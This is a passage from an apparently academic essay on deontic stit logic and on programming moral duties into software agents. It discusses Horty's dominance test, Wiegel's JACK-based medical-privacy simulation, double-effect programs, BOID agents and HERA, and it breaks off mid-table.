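Comparing actions case by case requires cases that are independent of the agent's choice. Suppose studying gives a student an 80% chance of passing and slacking only 10%. Slacking is worth 6 if she passes and 2 if she fails, while studying is worth 4 and 0. Slacking is better in each case, but studying has the higher expected value, 3.2 compared with 2.4. Horty's test yields no duty to slack, because passing is not another agent's choice and so the test does not treat passing and failing as separate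 cases. It yields no duty to study either, because the ranges of values for studying (0 to 4) and slacking (2 to 6) overlap.

Because Horty's original test doesn't use probabilities, it neither requires nor forbids an unreasonable gamble. Broersen has since developed a probabilistic version of stit, but Horty's test remains useful where nobody knows the odds. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) applies it to machines. In that paper, the tree of histories comes from running an automaton that models all the agents and can continue in more than one way.

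### Duties of one agent and duties of two

Stit theory assumes that agents who choose at the same moment choose independently, so every combination of their choices is possible. One agent therefore cannot see to it that another sees to something. Suppose a manager's choice guaranteed that an assistant saw to it that a client was informed. In the deliberative sense of seeing to it, the assistant must also have had a choice that did not guarantee that the client was informed. By independence, the assistant could have made that choice whatever the manager did, so the manager's choice could not have guaranteed that the assistant saw to it.

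Van den Hoven and Lokhorst conclude that anyone who wants something done should do it themselves. This advice is impractical in a large organisation, but a manager can still have a duty to give an order or grant permission. In one of Wiegel's formulas, for example, someone who may do A may also see to it that another person is permitted to do A.

Some outcomes need more than one agent. In another Bochum exercise, Rick and Morty are organising a party, and it would be best if guests A and B were both invited. Each host can invite one guest or do nothing, and each combination of their choices is given a numerical value.

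| | Morty invites A | Morty invites B | Morty does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick invites A | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Rick invites B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rick does nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rick does better by inviting somebody than by doing nothing, whatever Morty does. But inviting A is better only if Morty invites B, and inviting B is better only if Morty invites A. Rick therefore ought to invite A or B, but he has no duty to invite either one in particular. The same is true of Morty. Neither has a duty to see to it that both guests are invited, since neither can guarantee it.

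The logic finds the pair's duty by treating Rick and Morty as a single agent who can choose any of the nine combinations. The two combinations worth 10 are optimal, and in both, A and B receive invitations. The pair therefore ought to see to it that both guests are invited. If Rick and Morty both invite A, they fail in this duty even though each has done his individual duty, so an experimenter who recorded only individual violations would find none.

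Two agents can also fulfil their duty as a pair while each breaks an individual duty. In a further exercise, the party goes well if at least one of Rick and Morty brings wine, or if Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer. Each ought to bring wine, because it is the only choice that works whatever the other does. If they bring snacks and beer instead, the party still goes well, but neither has done what he individually ought to do.

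It seems harsh to blame them when the party went well. Horty has another ought, which he calls orthodox, and it depends on what the others actually did. Morty brought beer, so Rick's snacks were as good as wine, and Rick did nothing wrong by this standard.

Horty illustrates the difference with two drivers heading towards each other on a one-lane road. They will collide unless exactly one of them swerves, and they cannot communicate. By the dominance test, neither driver has a duty to swerve or to continue. If both continue and crash, one of them can say afterwards that he ought to have swerved. Pigozzi and van der Torre explain that this is the orthodox ought, which is backward-looking, while the dominance ought is forward-looking. The driver may regret his choice, but he is not to blame for it. A simulation that scores agents by the orthodox ought will therefore count some unlucky choices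 as wrongdoing.

Paul Bartha's 2002 review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* criticises Horty for giving each history a single value that applies to everyone. Horty can prove that if a group's choice is optimal by the orthodox standard, so is each member's. Bartha objects that this rules out the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. He suggests letting the ranking of histories vary from one agent to another. The gambling example already seems to need this, because the gambler's winnings are the bookmaker's losses, so all the outcomes are equally good if both people's money counts equally. Bartha notes that a different example, such as a decision about research that might bring either cheap energy or nuclear disaster, could avoid the problem.

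### Adding time, knowledge and intention

The tree of histories contains time, but basic stit has no operators for it. A physician who ought to see to it that a patient knows a result could therefore delay for years without clearly breaking the duty. Lokhorst suggested adding temporal logic to DEAL, which would turn it into "DETAIL". Wiegel left this for future research, along with joint action by teams.

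Other logicians have since added much of what was missing. Lorini's *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* adds operators for the past, the future and the joint action of all agents, and uses them to express commitments and duties to achieve something. Van Berkel and Lyon's logic also has past and future operators. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) continues this work with a logic in which time advances in separate steps, as it does in most simulations.

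Temporal operators do not settle how an agent's future conduct should affect its present duties. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss the case of Professor Procrastinate, who has been invited to review a book. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. Declining is worth 5, or 4 if he writes the review anyway. He can write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off.

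Horty can apply the dominance test to strategies, which are series of choices. The best strategy is to accept and then write, so Procrastinate ought to accept. Philosophers who agree are called possibilists. If the test covers only the present choice, accepting leads to 10 or 0 and declining to 5 or 4, so he has no duty to accept. Actualists go further and say he ought to decline, because he will not in fact write the review. The one-step test does not support that conclusion, since it leaves open whether he will write the review.

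Basic stit also ignores what agents know. Someone facing a pack of face-down cards can pick the queen of diamonds, in the sense that one of her available choices guarantees it. But *Doing without action types* (2020) points out that she may not know which card it is. Under the dominance test, she ought to pick the queen if doing so would save a life, but this is little use to her as advice if she can't tell which card to pick.

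An agent can also be unaware of a seemingly obvious duty because it lacks information. Suppose a coin already lies under a cup. Betting on heads pays 10 if the coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails, while not betting pays 10 either way. If the coin shows heads, both options are equally good and there is no duty. If it shows tails, the agent ought not to bet. An agent that cannot see the coin therefore does not know that it ought not to bet, even though betting can never pay more than not betting.

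Ramírez Abarca and Broersen address such puzzles in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019). The objective ought depends on the actual situation. The subjective ought compares actions across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Not betting is never worse than betting and sometimes better, so the agent has a subjective duty not to bet. The subjective ought seems the fairer standard for judging an artificial agent with limited information, though the objective ought still shows whether better information would have changed the agent's duty.

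Knowledge also matters for responsibility. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) formalises several ways the law takes account of a person's state of mind. Under strict liability, a pharmacist who hands out a contaminated drug is at fault simply for doing so, which stit can express as [i stit A]. To do it knowingly, she must also know that she is doing it, written K_i[i stit A].

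Knowing that an action will cause harm is different from aiming at the harm. Broersen has begun a stit analysis of intentional action. Wiegel's agents get their intentions from the BDI model instead, so an experimenter can compare the plan an agent selected with what it brought about.

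## Programming a prohibition

Wiegel programs his agents in JACK, which extends the Java programming language with components for beliefs, goals and plans. His translation from logic into these components works fairly well for a duty to do something, such as informing a patient. A duty not to do something is harder to translate, because it is not obvious what the program should contain.

### From logic to JACK

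| In the logic | In JACK |
|---|---|
| i believes that A | A row in a table of beliefs, called a beliefset |
| i desires A | A goal event |
| i intends A | A plan that the agent has selected |
| [i stit A] | The steps of a plan, such as sending a message |
| O[i stit A] | No counterpart; the programmer writes a plan and sets conditions that make it run whenever the duty applies |

Each row of a beliefset is called a tuple and records one belief. In one of Wiegel's examples, a patient has a good heart, good lungs and a bad liver, which are stored as three tuples. To find out about the liver, the agent sends a query with a blank for the condition, and JACK fills in "bad".

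The logical arrow, "if ... then", can be translated into a program in more than one way. For example, Wiegel can program the formula "if i desires A, then i intends A" so that a goal event causes the agent to select a plan, or so that the goal event arises only when a plan is already running. The two programs behave differently. Some translations are impossible in JACK. Only plans and outside sources can change a beliefset, and a goal event cannot, so wanting something to be true never directly makes the agent believe it.

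### Which plans may run

A plan has to pass two tests before it can run. Suppose a patient called Drostel asks Dr Elby's software agent for a test result:

1. JACK finds the agent's plans for handling this type of event, a request for information.
2. The relevance test examines the event. A plan for answering patients passes if the request comes from a patient.
3. The context test consults the agent's beliefs. The plan passes if a beliefset records that Elby is Drostel's physician.
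4. If several plans pass both tests, the agent has to choose between them.

The context test can succeed more than once. Wiegel describes an agent that helps members of its own tribe. If its beliefs include three members in need, JACK creates three copies of the plan, one for each. The programmer decides whether the agent runs one copy, tries them in turn until one succeeds, or runs them all. This programming choice determines whether the agent has a duty to help somebody or everybody in need.

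Events can also arise without a request. In an example from Agent Oriented Software's *JACK Intelligent Agents Agent Manual* (2012), an agent monitors reactor vessels, and JACK posts an event whenever a reading exceeds 300 but does not post it again while the reading stays the same. A programmer who used this mechanism for a duty to warn would have to program a second warning separately, in case nobody responded to the first.

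### True, false or unknown

JACK has two kinds of beliefset. A closed-world beliefset stores only true statements and treats everything else as false. An open-world beliefset stores true and false statements and treats everything else as unknown.

Wiegel uses open-world beliefsets for moral rules. He points out that with a closed-world list of morally good acts, anything the designer forgot to include would count as wrong. If a closed-world list of forbidden acts includes shooting and strangling but omits poisoning, the agent will treat poisoning as permitted. With open-world beliefs, the program can detect that it has no rule for poisoning and perhaps ask a person.

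This only helps if the programmer uses the third value. As Agent Oriented Software explains, a query that finds no matching tuple returns "false". If a context test only checks whether the beliefset lists an act as forbidden, poisoning will pass, as it would in a closed world. A stricter test would check whether the beliefset lists the act as permitted, but this would also block every harmless act that nobody had thought to list.

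### A duty to inform

Wiegel programs an obligation as a plan. To an engineer, he says, feeding a poor person and blowing one's nose are both just sequences of actions. A plan becomes a duty through the information attached to it and the way the agent reasons about it. If the tests succeed in every situation where the duty applies, and no other plan competes, the agent cannot break the duty. Wiegel admits that this removes some of the most interesting moral questions, though it is a useful way to protect privacy.

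His example is a plan for telling patients that their health is getting worse, for instance that their blood sugar is rising. The context test in the printed code is "evHC.Value > 20", so the plan runs when the value is above 20. However, he describes the plan as running when the value is below a certain threshold. If that threshold is also 20, the printed code would warn a patient with a value of 25 but not one with a value of 15, and the plan he describes would do the opposite.

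The mistake is probably in the explanation, since a test for high values suits rising blood sugar better. If it had been in the code, JACK could not have detected it, because "> 20" and "< 20" are both valid instructions. Only somebody who compared the code with the intended rule would notice.

Even with the sign corrected, the plan would not fully match Wiegel's formula for the physician's duty. The plan uses a threshold that the formula does not contain, and it only sends the patient a message, while the formula requires that the patient knows. JACK lets a plan wait for a reply before it continues, which would bring the plan closer to the formula, although a reply does not prove that the patient understood.

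### Three designs for "do not kill"

Wiegel starts with an agent that believes it ought not to kill, so it desires not to kill, and therefore intends not to kill. The belief becomes a tuple and the desire becomes a goal event, but the intention has to be a plan, so the agent needs a plan for not killing.

He first considers writing a plan for not killing and ranking it above all others, so that it would take precedence whenever the agent had a reason to shoot somebody. But the plan has no obvious content, because no particular action constitutes not killing. Drinking coffee would qualify, but so would almost anything else that does not involve shooting someone. An empty plan would also fail, because it would override harmless ways of achieving the goal that the shooting would serve. A relief robot trying to clear a doorway might then neither shoot the person standing there nor ask them to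 move.

This design also gives permission a strange meaning. An act is permissible when the agent has no obligation not to do it, so if obligations are plans, shooting somebody is permissible whenever the agent has no plan for not shooting.

Wiegel concludes that nobody can program killing directly. An agent could carry out instructions to fire a gun or administer a drug, but not an instruction to "kill". Killing is a class of acts that have the same result, and nobody can list them all. He notes that a duty to save a life does not have this problem, because one successful method is enough, whereas a ban on killing has to exclude every method.

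His next design drops the special plan and adds a precondition to each plan that might kill. The context test of a plan for firing a gun would check the list of obligations and exceptions, and fail if firing would break a rule. This is easy to program, but it scatters the prohibition across the whole agent. The designer has to foresee which plans could kill and which moral rules will apply wherever the agent works, and could easily overlook a plan for giving a patient the usual dose of a drug. The design also removes a plan before the agent can compare it with the alternatives, which is a problem if killing might be justified in exceptional cases.

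Wiegel thinks preconditions are practical in a limited setting such as a hospital, where the relevant values change slowly and designers know most of the plans in advance.

In his final design, each plan refers to the states it may bring about, and the agent compares these with a list of forbidden states. Forbidding the state of somebody being dead, for example, avoids having to list all the ways of killing. The program reads the list from one place when it starts, so an experimenter can change the rules without rewriting the plans. If the check cannot settle whether a plan is permissible, the agent considers it further alongside the other plans.

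The outcome check is the best of the three designs, but only if the agent can predict what its plans will do. Wiegel acknowledges that designers can specify some consequences in advance but that others depend on circumstances they cannot foresee. JACK has a function that looks for conditions under which a goal would succeed, and he suggests using it to predict the consequences of an act. Without such predictions, the agent cannot exclude any plan in advance, and the design has the same problems as the special plan for not killing.

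Even with perfect knowledge of the possible consequences, the designer has to decide how likely a death must be before the check rejects a plan. Surgery may kill a patient, so an agent that rejected every plan that *may* lead to death could not perform it. The stit operator requires a guaranteed outcome, so a check that used it would be too permissive and would allow a poison that kills nine people out of ten.

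### Do prohibitions concern acts or outcomes?

Wiegel argues that moral commands such as "do not kill" are really about the outcomes of actions, although they seem to be about the actions themselves. He says that trying to program the commands revealed this.

Wiegel's argument proves less than he suggests. No single movement is the act of killing, but the same is true of many ordinary acts. He contrasts lying with raising one's hand, which he thinks somebody can simply be told to do, yet he concedes in a footnote that there are many ways to raise a hand. A robot needs detailed motor instructions for both. The need for further instructions shows that an act's description is general, but not that only the result matters.

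Lying is a harder case for Wiegel's claim that prohibitions concern outcomes. Suppose two people tell the police that a shop was closed on Sunday, when it was open. One believes it was closed, and the other knows it was open. Both leave the police with the same false belief, using the same words, but only the second has lied. Wiegel replies that a liar still brings something about, a description that does not match what the liar believes. But that mismatch is between the speaker's words and the speaker's own mind. If it counts as an outcome, then almost any feature of an act does, and the claim has little content.

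A program could detect simple lies without predicting any consequences. Before an agent sent a message, it could compare the content with its own beliefset and stop if the two conflicted. This check is a precondition, but it applies only to sending messages, so it avoids much of the scattering across different kinds of step that makes preconditions awkward for prohibiting killing. It would not catch an agent that misled people with carefully chosen truths.

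The difference between killing and letting die creates another problem. Suppose a robot nurse finds a patient choking. If the outcome check examines only plans for action, the robot can stand by without breaking a rule. If the designer adds "do nothing" to the list of plans, standing by leads to the same forbidden state as smothering the patient, and the check treats them alike. Many people think both are wrong but smothering is worse. A list of forbidden states cannot represent this view, because the patient is dead in both cases.

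Stit logic can at least separate a duty not to bring about the death from a duty to prevent it, as it did for the help desk and the medical file. Wiegel describes the forbidden states as those a plan may "bring about", which already refers to what the agent does as well as to the outcome. His conclusion is more convincing as practical advice. A programmer usually needs to know the outcome to recognise an act as killing, but may also need to know who caused it, how, and what they believed.

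### Intention and double effect

Some moral principles depend on what the agent intends. According to the doctrine of double effect, an act that causes harm can be permissible if the harm is a side effect, but not if the agent aims at the harm or uses it to achieve a good end. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord turn the doctrine into a program in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Their program approves an action if it meets these conditions:

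- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They also mention a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but leave it out because it is hard to reason about what the agent would have preferred.

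The operator I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t. The program derives intentions from duties. An agent intends to fulfil a duty if it knows what situation it is in, believes that it has the duty in that situation, and does have it. In JACK, by contrast, the plan an agent selects can have several effects, and the selection does not show which of them the agent wanted.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test the program on two trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for two people, whom the agent has a duty to save. In one case, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a third person in front of it. Either action saves two people and kills one. Each death has a value of −1, and the benefit must exceed the harm by more than 0.5.

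Switching and pushing both pass the tests for benefit and intention. The agent intends to save the two people because that is its duty, and the program cannot derive an intention to kill the third. To decide whether the third person's death is a means, the program removes that person from its description of the situation. Switching would still save the two people, so the death is a side effect. With nobody to push, the two would die, so the death in the pushing case is a means. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing. A list of forbidden states could not distinguish the two actions, because the same person dies in both.

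Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Hauser and colleagues in which many people made choices that fitted the doctrine. This is evidence that people ordinarily understand prohibitions to concern more than outcomes. It does not show that they are right to draw the distinction, and a utilitarian would say they are not.

The test for means is crude, as its inventors acknowledge. It can give odd results when the good and bad effects involve the same object. For example, chemotherapy may save a patient but make her hair fall out. If the program removes the patient from the description, it can no longer show that she survives, so it seems to count her hair loss as the means of saving her. A medical robot would need a better test, since most side effects of a treatment happen to the patient.

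The test for intention has a weakness similar to that of a closed-world beliefset. If the program cannot prove that an agent intends a death, the agent counts as not intending it. An agent would therefore appear innocent if the programmer left its malicious goal out of the description.

It is also unclear what an agent should do if it fails this test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must hit either a person or a dog. The cars have the same options and assign the same values to outcomes, but one has learned to like killing dogs. If both hit the dog, only the car that doesn't intend to kill it complies with the doctrine. This seems a reasonable way to judge the cars but an alarming way to control them, because it forbids the car that likes killing dogs from hitting the dog, which leaves it only the option of hitting the person. Intention may be more useful for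 judging an agent than for choosing its next action.

The example also means that nobody can check compliance from behaviour alone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a complete black box would be impossible to verify, since anyone who asked about its intentions would have to trust its answers. They require access to at least a system's intentions and prohibitions. A conventional planning program and a JACK agent with a goal event both meet part of this requirement, because each is given an explicit goal.

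### What the agent needs to know

All of these designs assume that the agent can recognise a moral problem. Wiegel asks how an agent would know that scratching one's ear is morally uninteresting. A programmer's label of "harmless" would not always be right, because at an auction the same movement might be taken as a bid and commit a client's savings.

Once an agent has noticed that an act might matter, it must decide which rules apply. In Wiegel's example, the agent has to recognise that hitting somebody without cause is a case of hurting a fellow human being. Speech can be harder to classify, because its moral significance may depend on what the speaker hopes to achieve. "It would be a shame if your shop burned down" could be sympathy or a threat. The agent then has to foresee the direct and indirect effects of its act, and how the people affected would regard them.

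Wiegel's agents store general rules, such as the rule against lying, in one beliefset and particular acts, such as saying "I'm a millionaire", in another. For each act, the designer, not the agent, enters its type, whom it affects, what its consequences are and how the affected person would evaluate them. The agent looks up these labels and applies the rules to them, so it can reach the correct verdict about a lie without being able to recognise one that nobody has labelled.

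The trolley program depends on its designers in much the same way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supply the value of each death and the duty to save the two people. They would prefer the agent to work out this duty from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters also tell human participants whom to save.

Fixed labels are acceptable in an experiment about what follows from a rule, because any surprising result must then come from the rule and not from a mistake in perception. They are much less suitable for a machine that faces unfamiliar situations. Wiegel compares his approach to early speech recognition, which worked first in fields such as law and medicine, where words had fewer possible meanings. He expected agents to do more of the classification themselves as technology improved, but in 2007 he thought that training neural networks for this would be slow and produce very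 modest results. This is no longer true now that large language models exist.

Some moral theories demand more of this knowledge than others. If people discern their duties by intuition, for example, a programmer has to work out what they are discerning and how. In his thesis, Wiegel considers rejecting theories whose demands prove impossible to program, but thinks it is too early to do so. A proposition accompanying the thesis goes further, claiming that the harder an account of moral knowledge is to implement, the more likely it is to be fruitless. But difficulty of implementation is weak evidence against a theory. Programmers spent decades trying to make computers recognise faces, even though people could already do it perfectly well.

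## Making an agent choose between conflicting duties

An agent can recognise all its duties and still be unable to fulfil them together. Wiegel describes such a case in his life-insurance simulation. A patient has applied for a policy and given his doctor written consent to answer the insurer's question about one ailment. The doctor notices that the patient has given the insurer false information about something else. For example, the question might concern a knee operation, while the patient, who smokes twenty cigarettes a day, has written that he never smoked. The doctor has a duty to be truthful and also to protect the patient's privacy.

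Standard deontic logic turns two opposed duties into a contradiction. A JACK program can contain both because it represents each duty as a plan, and several plans can pass their context tests at once, but the agent still has to choose one plan.

### Fixed order, ranking and deliberation

Under the mechanism Wiegel calls prominence, the agent tries its plans in the order they are available and moves on to the next if one fails. This takes almost no computation, but it hides the moral priority in the layout of the program, where somebody tidying the code could reverse it. Moving on after a failure can also be dangerous. If the plan for protecting privacy comes first and fails because of a lost connection, the agent will go on to the plan to tell the insurer everything.

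Precedence gives each plan an explicit rank, which an experimenter can read and change to see what difference it makes. But the ranks don't vary with the stakes, so if privacy outranks truthfulness, the agent will put privacy first whether the patient has concealed a smoking habit or a fatal illness.

Wiegel compares both mechanisms to what the philosopher John Pollock called quick and inflexible modules. People catch a ball without calculating its path, and most know without deliberating that torturing a helpless animal is wrong. The comparison works for clear cases but not for the doctor's, which is unclear.

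For harder cases, Wiegel proposes meta-level reasoning. A special plan collects all the plans that apply, gathers more information and weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each plan in that situation. The doctor's agent could find out whether smoking affects the premium, or ask the patient to correct the form. If the patient agrees, the agent no longer has to choose between its duties. Meta-level reasoning takes longer, and somebody still has to program how the agent should weigh what it finds.

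### Selfish and social agents

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes a whole agent based on ranking. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a component for each. Every component contains rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". The agent starts from its observations and applies a rule if it has accepted *a* and has not accepted the opposite of *w*. When several rules apply, it uses the one with the highest priority first. Each new conclusion goes back to the belief component so the agent can work out what follows from it. When no rule can add anything, the agent passes the resulting set of conclusions, called an extension, to a planner.

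An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. Obligations override desires in a social agent, desires override obligations in a selfish one, and intentions override both in a single-minded one.

One of their examples concerns a trip to a conference. The agent believes that the secretary has booked an expensive flight, and it intends to go. It ought not to spend too much on the trip, which now means taking a cheap hotel, but it wants a better one. Two single-minded agents handle this differently:

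- With the order beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires, the agent accepts the flight and the trip, then the duty to economise, and concludes that it will stay in a cheap hotel. The desire for a better hotel now contradicts what it has accepted, so the agent cannot apply it.
- With the order beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations, the agent accepts the flight and the trip, then the desire, and ends up in the better hotel.

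A social agent can still neglect a duty if it is also single-minded. If it intends to go to the cinema, it will go despite an obligation to visit its mother, unless it reconsiders the intention. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) states that socially responsible BOID agents always choose actions that fulfil their obligations, but this can be true only if obligations outrank intentions too.

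These agent types do not help the doctor, because truthfulness and privacy are both obligations. In *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) distinguish conflicts between components from conflicts within a single component, and ordering the components cannot settle the second kind. The 2001 design offers two remedies. The programmer can give each rule its own priority, which is Wiegel's precedence again. Or the agent can build several extensions and choose among them, perhaps at random or by picking the one that overlaps most with the others. Broersen and colleagues admit that all their suggested ways of choosing have drawbacks. In one version of their prototype, rules within a component apply in the order in which they appear in the program, which amounts to prominence.

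Building complete extensions before choosing lets an agent consider the duties that would follow from each choice. Broersen and colleagues borrow the example of Al, who has a duty to do a task for Bob and an incompatible duty to do one for Chris. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al seem unreliable. An agent that compared only the two tasks would overlook the duty to tell Bob.

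A ranking can also go wrong because the agent applies its rules one at a time. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, gives the example of an agent that intends to go to a party. If it goes, it ought to drink with its friends, and it wants to drive. If it drives, it intends not to drink. If the agent ranks intentions above obligations and obligations above desires, it accepts the party first, then the duty to drink, then the desire to drive. The intention not to drink applies only after the agent has accepted driving, and by then it has already accepted drinking, so it ends up drinking and driving.

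Broersen also says that such an agent's morality really comes from the programmer who supplied the rules. He suggests adding a component for general principles such as fairness and proportionality, but does not say how it would work.

### An insurance application with five roles

Wiegel's simulation has five roles: the client, the client's own doctor (the attending physician), the insurer's physician, an administrative employee and a medical underwriter, who assesses the application. They handle six kinds of data: the client's personal details, the product requested, the client's medical information, the insurer's acceptance policy, the written consent and the insurer's request to the attending physician.

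Wiegel takes the idea of a sphere from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that an advantage in one area of life, such as politics, should not give someone dominance in another, such as trade. In the simulation, a sphere is a permitted use of information. The insurer may use the client's data to decide on the application, and anonymised data to make policy. The attending physician may discuss only what the consent covers. Each piece of data is labelled with its sphere, and each request includes its purpose, so the program can compare the two.

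A table assigns rights and duties to each role. For medical data, it contains these entries:

| Role | May provide data | May consent or delegate | May use data | Must tell the truth | Must protect privacy | May decide on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Administrative employee | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medical underwriter | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
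| Insurer's physician | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attending physician | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Writing the rules out like this makes gaps easier to find. In another of Wiegel's test situations, the client puts the medical form in the wrong envelope and it reaches the administrative employee. According to the table, the employee has no right to use the form, but she also has no duty to protect the client's privacy, although most people would assume she does.

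Wiegel's most unusual decision is to model information as an agent. Ordinarily, a person or department guards a file and decides who sees it. In the simulation, an information agent keeps the data accurate, gives access to those entitled to it and informs those who have to be told. Wiegel expects this to make the rules more consistent and to avoid conflicts of interest, since a human guardian has other interests. He considers the objection that such an agent is too mechanical and could not tell a white lie to be kind. He replies that ethicists have not specified the exceptions precisely enough to program, and that applying moral rules more strictly may do more good than harm overall. The simulation does not test this second claim.

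In the case of the patient who smokes, using an information agent shifts the conflict to that agent but doesn't resolve it. The agent manages his medical file and must both keep the data accurate and restrict access to it, while the insurer holds a false version.

### Formalising the doctor's duties

In Wiegel's formula for the duty to inform, Physician(y, x) → O[y stit K_x A], y is the physician, x the patient and A a fact about the patient's health. He also writes a ban on disclosure without consent. With the letters in the same roles (his printed version swaps physician and patient in the condition), it is:

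(Physician(y, x) ∧ ¬Consent(x)) → F[y stit K_z A]

If patient x has not consented, doctor y must not see to it that any person z knows A. Because z could be the patient, the doctor would have both a duty to tell him his own test results and a duty not to. The ban therefore needs the condition that z is not x.

The formula also treats consent as all or nothing. The patient with the knee operation has consented to something, so ¬Consent(x) is false and the ban no longer protects any of his medical facts. Wiegel's spheres can make the necessary distinction in the program, but the formula has to record what the consent covers and who may be told:

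(Physician(y, x) ∧ z ≠ x ∧ ¬Consent(x, A, z)) → F[y stit K_z A]

Whether the doctor faces a conflict now depends on what truthfulness requires. If it only forbids lying, she can answer the question about the knee, say nothing about smoking and fulfil both duties. The conflict arises if she must also correct other people's false beliefs:

(K_y A ∧ B_z ¬A) → O[y stit K_z A]

Under a wide duty of truthfulness, a person who knows a fact ought to ensure that anyone who believes it is false comes to know it. If a doctor knows that a patient smokes and the insurer believes otherwise, the doctor has a duty to inform the insurer and a duty not to. Wiegel mentions a possible obligation to prevent falsehoods from persisting or spreading, but the table lists only a duty for everyone to tell the truth. A designer could remove the dilemma by choosing this narrower duty, and many doctors would probably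 agree with that choice. The designs below are more informative if the doctor has the wider duty.

Wiegel holds that only requests for information and changes in data set off moral reasoning about information. The insurer has not asked about smoking, and the patient's file has not changed, but Wiegel would count the discovery of a false belief as a change in data, so it could still trigger the doctor's duty. While programming, he noticed that the two events differ morally. Someone who requests information at least suspects that it exists, whereas people affected by a change may not know about it and so depend more on others to inform them.

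### What the runs showed

Wiegel reports that the roles, rights, duties and exchanges of information could all run as software. The individual plans were simpler than he had expected, and their context tests usually had one to four variables. The connections between plans were difficult, because one agent's plan sends a message that triggers another agent's plan, and so on. After adding several agents, he found it very hard to keep track of everything, even with software to help. Modelling information as agents also increased the number of messages and the processing time. Once the basic mechanisms were in place, however, adding more agents was fairly easy.

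He writes that complexity grows exponentially, but gives no measurements. Five roles, six kinds of data, three spheres and six actions multiply to 540 combinations, and a sixth role would raise this to 648. Growth would be exponential when comparing every possible set of rules, because each combination can be permitted or not. For 540 combinations, there are 2^540 possible sets, a number with 163 digits.

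To follow what was happening, Wiegel devised diagrams that highlight everyone who knows a particular fact and show the "Chinese walls" it should not cross. In his example, a client's personal details may pass between the administrative and medical departments but not to the policy-makers. The diagrams were a prototype he had not yet connected to the simulation.

The results are weakest on conflicting duties. Wiegel says that meta-level plans capture the choice between courses of action, and his illustration includes one for choosing between plans that include informing a stakeholder and protecting privacy. But according to a footnote, the meta-level plan in this example is empty, and the agent decides by prominence and precedence. The illustration therefore shows that an agent can have conflicting duties and select one by rank, but not that it can weigh them. Wiegel does not report what the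 doctor's agent did about the patient's lie.

### Ranking principles instead of duties

In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) propose a way to fill the empty plan. They criticise a later paper by Wiegel and Jan van den Berg for treating ethical reasoning only as meta-level reasoning, without representing the principles behind it. Their own agent has a theory of the good, made up of moral values and rules, and a theory of the right, made up of principles for deciding what is acceptable overall. For example, stealing may be bad under the theory of the good but acceptable under the theory of the right when a starving orphan takes an apple.

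The agent works out which actions are possible, which it desires and which its moral rules support. It then judges whether each action is acceptable under each ethical principle, and uses a ranking of the principles to choose between the actions.

In one example, a man is hiding in the agent's house from a killer, who asks where he is. The agent's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and it also wants to avoid trouble. It judges its options by three ranked principles. Refusing to answer satisfies all three. Telling the truth satisfies the highest-ranked principle, the doctrine of double effect, but fails the principle of avoiding whatever a moral rule forbids. Lying fails both. The agent refuses to answer, but only because a tie-breaking rule makes it consult the lower-ranked principles. Without that rule, telling the killer where the man is would be as right as refusing.

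Suppose the top-ranked principle of the doctor's agent is to avoid whatever a moral rule forbids. If its rules forbid lying and unauthorised disclosure, it will answer the question about the knee and say nothing about smoking. If they also forbid leaving somebody deceived, the principle rules out both silence and disclosure, and the agent has to decide using its other principles. The agent's choice therefore depends heavily on how the designer words the moral rules, as well as on how the principles are ranked.

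The separation is more useful for judging other agents. In a test program, Robin Hood judges Little John unethical for giving money to Peter, whom Robin does not believe to be poor. When the program replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's, Robin approves. Similarly, the insurer's agent could condemn the doctor's silence under its own rules but approve of it under the medical profession's rules. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightness, so it cannot represent one option as only slightly better than another.

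### Checking one act against several principles

In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe HERA, a software library that checks an act against several moral principles without requiring the agent to rank them. They argue that an act that satisfies several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a person when the principles conflict.

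The designer describes the situation as a causal model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, the value of each consequence and what the agent intends. HERA's utilitarian principle permits the action with the highest total value. Its Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. HERA also applies the doctrine of double effect, which rules out using harm as a means to an end.

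The doctor's case fits a small model of this kind. Telling the insurer causes a breach of privacy, and the breach causes the insurer to correct its records, which is what the doctor intends. Staying silent has neither consequence, and its total value is zero.

| Principle | Tell the insurer | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with breach −2 and correction +5 | Permitted | Forbidden |
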